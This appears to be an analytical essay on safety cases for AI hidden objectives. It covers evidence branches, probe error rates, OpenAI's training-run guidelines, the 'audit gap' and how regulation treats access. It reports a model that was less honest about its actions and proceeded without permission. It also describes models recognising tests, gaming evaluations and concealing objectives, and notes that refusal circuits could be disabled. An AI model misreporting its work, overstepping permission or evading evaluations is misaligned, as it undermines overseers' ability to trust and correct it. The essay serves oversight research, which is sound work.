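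A safety case starts with a claim, for instance that a reactor will shut down safely if it loses power. An argument divides this claim into smaller ones and explains why they are enough to establish it. Each smaller claim rests on evidence, such as test results or maintenance records. A good safety case also lists what safety engineers call defeaters, which are reasons why the evidence might be wrong or the conclusion might not follow from it.

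### An example with three branches

Suppose a bank wants a model to review changes to its payment software. The model can approve a change but can't install it. The developer claims that the model "has no hidden objective that would matter in this use". A hidden tendency to flatter programmers might not matter much here, but a tendency to approve code with deliberate weaknesses would.

| Branch | Smaller claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
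|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Training did not reward the model for approving unsafe code or hiding its actions | Reviews of the data, the graders and a sample of episodes | A bad objective can develop from data that looks harmless |
| Behavioural evaluation | The model reports planted weaknesses in realistic reviews | Test results, including versions that look less like tests | The model may recognise the tests |
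| Internal inspection | The model's activations show no sign of concealment when it approves a change | Probe readings, with error rates measured on model organisms | A natural objective may leave different traces from a planted one |

These three claims establish the main one only if an objective missed by one branch is unlikely to be missed by the other two. A writer can easily overlook this assumption because it has no branch of its own.

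Suppose that 5 per cent of such models have a harmful hidden objective, that each branch misses 30 per cent of them, and that no branch raises a false alarm. If the branches are conditionally independent, 2.7 per cent of the flawed models pass all three (0.3³), and three clean results lower the probability of a harmful objective from 5 to 0.14 per cent. But suppose that one flawed model in ten has an objective that every branch misses, perhaps because it concerns a situation nobody considered. Each branch can still miss 30 per cent overall, but 11 per cent of the flawed models now pass all three. The probability of a harmful objective after three clean results is then about 0.6 per cent, four times as high.

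To test the assumption, researchers could plant hidden objectives in a set of models, have separate teams run the three branches without sharing results, and count the models that all three miss. The training records would have to leave out any document that describes the planted objective. With 100 models, researchers would expect about three joint misses if the branches were independent and eleven in the second case. By the rule of three, they would need 300 models without a joint miss to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, and AuditBench has 56.

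The developer can rely less on all three branches by adding a fourth about the bank's own controls. If a programmer carefully checks every approval, a hidden objective is less likely to cause harm. The UK's AISI accepts arguments based on limited capability for existing models that could not cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control. More capable models will need other arguments. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* gives an early sketch of one based on evaluations, and states that the sketch lacks crucial details.

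Some researchers object that safety cases encourage motivated reasoning, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to find an argument. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises this objection, but also quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Working on them had made him think about rare failures that evaluations miss.

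### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim because each new level of AI capability adds complexity, making the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

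The guidelines place the most requirements on the training branch. According to 卜's report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, developers should review datasets both automatically and by hand, and use AI agents to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions so that investigators can later check what happened. For the behavioural branch, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists alignment evaluations, backtesting and worst-case stress tests, along with checks on whether the model is gaming them.

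The technical safeguards fall under alignment training, containment and monitoring, with no separate branch for internal inspection. Activation readings can form part of the monitoring, as they do in OpenAI's own system, but there they raise an alarm during a run rather than assess the model's objectives. Containment, like the bank's controls, limits what the model can do, whatever its aims.

OpenAI also proposes rules for judging the finished argument. A colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument, the company follows a plan to pause every affected run. These rules should reduce motivated reasoning, but the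 people who apply them still work for the company that wants to train the model.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases, and said it believed the responsible course was to train frontier models without live internet access. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its leading model. In internal tests, Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI did not need to inspect the model's internals to decide to hold it back, because a claim of safety fails if any one branch of the argument for it fails.

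Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count attempted misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would give the behavioural branch more evidence, since failed attempts are probably more common than successful ones.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments now expect assurances that nobody outside the companies can check. They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the level of access implied by the evidence a law accepts and the level independent checkers can get. They rank access on a scale from black-box to white-box, with a further level for access backed by state authority. They applied this scale to 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks, and found none whose claims outsiders could fully check.

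Some people think behavioural evidence can't show that hidden objectives or deception are absent. They therefore consider Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme the best existing model, because it is mostly limited to properties that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness.

To narrow the gap, Seth and Sankarapu want developers to give outside checkers three kinds of internal evidence under the present voluntary arrangements:

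- A probe predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour in question.
- Activation patching replaces activations at one point in the network with those from a different input. If the output changes, that part of the network helps produce the behaviour.
- A before-and-after comparison examines whether the probe's direction, or the relevant circuit, first appeared during safety training.

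Their example is the claim that a model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. An outside checker would repeat all three analyses on secure hardware that keeps the weights sealed, and publish the result even if the analyses failed. Someone other than the developer would set the minimum scores in advance, including an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe.

A probe can reach an AUROC of 0.95 and still miss about half of the cases it should catch at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, if its readings for the two kinds of case follow bell curves of equal width. Seth and Sankarapu would not rely on the probe alone, because they expect agreement among the three analyses to guard against error. But all three could share a mistake if researchers used the same badly labelled examples for each.

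A larger limitation is that the pilot accepts only claims that a checker can settle using held-out examples. A checker could settle whether a model refuses dangerous requests this way, but not whether it has a hidden objective. The pilot would therefore begin with properties that behavioural tests can already measure fairly well. It could still be useful for showing whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence.

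Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap. They think probes and small-scale patching are practical on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full patching on the largest models is not. They would reconsider their position if pilots showed that internal evidence was no better than good behavioural tests for identifying well-disguised misalignment. On AuditBench, the best prompting methods did better than the internal tools, which gives some reason to expect that result, though only for planted flaws.

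Both authors work at Lexsi Labs, a company in this field that could benefit if regulators asked for internal evidence. They also present the favourable experiments generously. For example, they quote the original detection rates for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes, which Cooney and colleagues found to be too high.

### What the laws ask for

Seth and Sankarapu's coding of the laws is weaker than their argument about evidence. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts. They give California's SB 53 their worst rating, although their own table records that it accepts test results and documents. A diagram then places it among the laws that need access to a model's internals. They give the Council of Europe's AI convention the middle rating, but they code it as assuming only behavioural access, which outside checkers have, so by their own rule it should get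 the best one. They seem to have rated some laws by the evidence they think should be necessary rather than the evidence the laws accept.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It does not require them to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. They must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any, and the law gives no outsider a right to inspect a model's activations. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although Seth and Sankarapu write that the law dropped the civil penalties of an earlier bill, SB 1047. It did drop that bill's independent audits, as they say.

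The law covers risks from models that escape oversight inside the company that develops them. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with the Californian and European rules in mind, so it applies to some internal uses as well as to released models. A developer can comply by describing its precautions, without establishing what the model's objectives are.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks, including loss of control, are acceptable, which resembles a safety case. They must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone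 qualified. Under the code, evaluators should have adequate access to the model, but no particular claim has to be supported by internal inspection.

Seth and Sankarapu also cite the Act's requirement that human overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly. That rule applies to high-risk uses such as recruitment. It concerns the people who supervise a system day to day and does not require evidence about hidden objectives.

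Audit requirements, such as the one in Illinois, bring in an outside checker, but how much this helps detect hidden objectives depends on what the auditor can examine. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own safety framework without running the model. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that lawmakers may have chosen to regulate procedures because nobody can yet verify the outcome. If so, the gap between checking procedures and verifying safety is partly deliberate, and regulators should not describe compliance as proof that a model is safe.

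In autumn 2026, the leading developers began to ask for stricter rules. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's global affairs chief, called for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and promised to support state laws until Congress acted. Amodei later proposed a federal law that would require independently audited risk assessments and let states set stricter rules. In December, people were still debating whether such a law should override state rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports the audits but doubts that any law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy.

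### Independent methods and independent checkers

A safety case benefits from both independent methods and independent evaluators, because having one does not provide the other. A developer's staff can run two methods that miss different flaws, but they have the same stake in both results. Outside evaluators have no product to release, but if they can only query the model, their results can be as misleading as the staff's when the model recognises tests.

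Suppose a probe fails to raise an alarm on 30 per cent of flawed models, and staff can build five equally reasonable versions of it. If the versions make independent errors and staff can choose afterwards which one to report, they can report a version that raised no alarm for 83 per cent of flawed models (1 − 0.7⁵). In practice the versions would share many errors, so the figure would be lower. Having an outsider choose the version and the alarm threshold in advance removes the problem, even if the developer's staff run the test.

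White-box access is still mostly limited to developers. According to Seth and Sankarapu, METR queries models under confidentiality agreements, and Apollo Research also receives some documents. AISI has had partial access to the internals of some models. Companies grant this access voluntarily, so they can narrow or withdraw it. The main evaluators are largely American and British, so other countries depend on them.

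In *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for wider access because auditors with white-box access can devise stronger attacks, interpret a model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. They treated access to documents, code and training data as separate from access to the model itself, whereas Seth and Sankarapu place both on the same scale. The separation fits the safety case better, because an auditor needs documents to check the training branch and activations to check the inspection branch, and either can be available without the other.

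In 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI followed. By December, Mowshowitz thought the companies were doing useful things but had not fully kept the promise, because they were protecting valuable intellectual property. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, for instance, covers selected training data. If OpenAI chooses the data, Apollo may never see the episodes that would raise doubts about the training branch.

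The companies' concerns are reasonable. A stolen copy of the weights would let someone run the model without its safeguards, and each extra person or machine with access creates another opportunity for theft. Evaluators who work with several developers might also reveal one company's training methods to another. The analysis can be dangerous too, because a researcher who finds the circuit behind a model's refusals knows what to disable to stop the model from refusing.

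Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal protections, such as secure premises and binding contracts. Sealed hardware like that in the pilot gives stronger protection, because the evaluator receives only the agreed results. It works well for a probe with a fixed threshold but poorly for an open-ended investigation, where each finding determines what to examine next. A developer could use sealed hardware for routine checks and let a few evaluators work on its premises when those checks raise a concern.

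Developers are also starting to set shared standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which will have to show that it is independent of its founders. OpenAI's leaders have separately proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, but the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

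OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The company has published scores for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from internal code. An embedded evaluator could repeat the measurement without the company having to release the code or the models.
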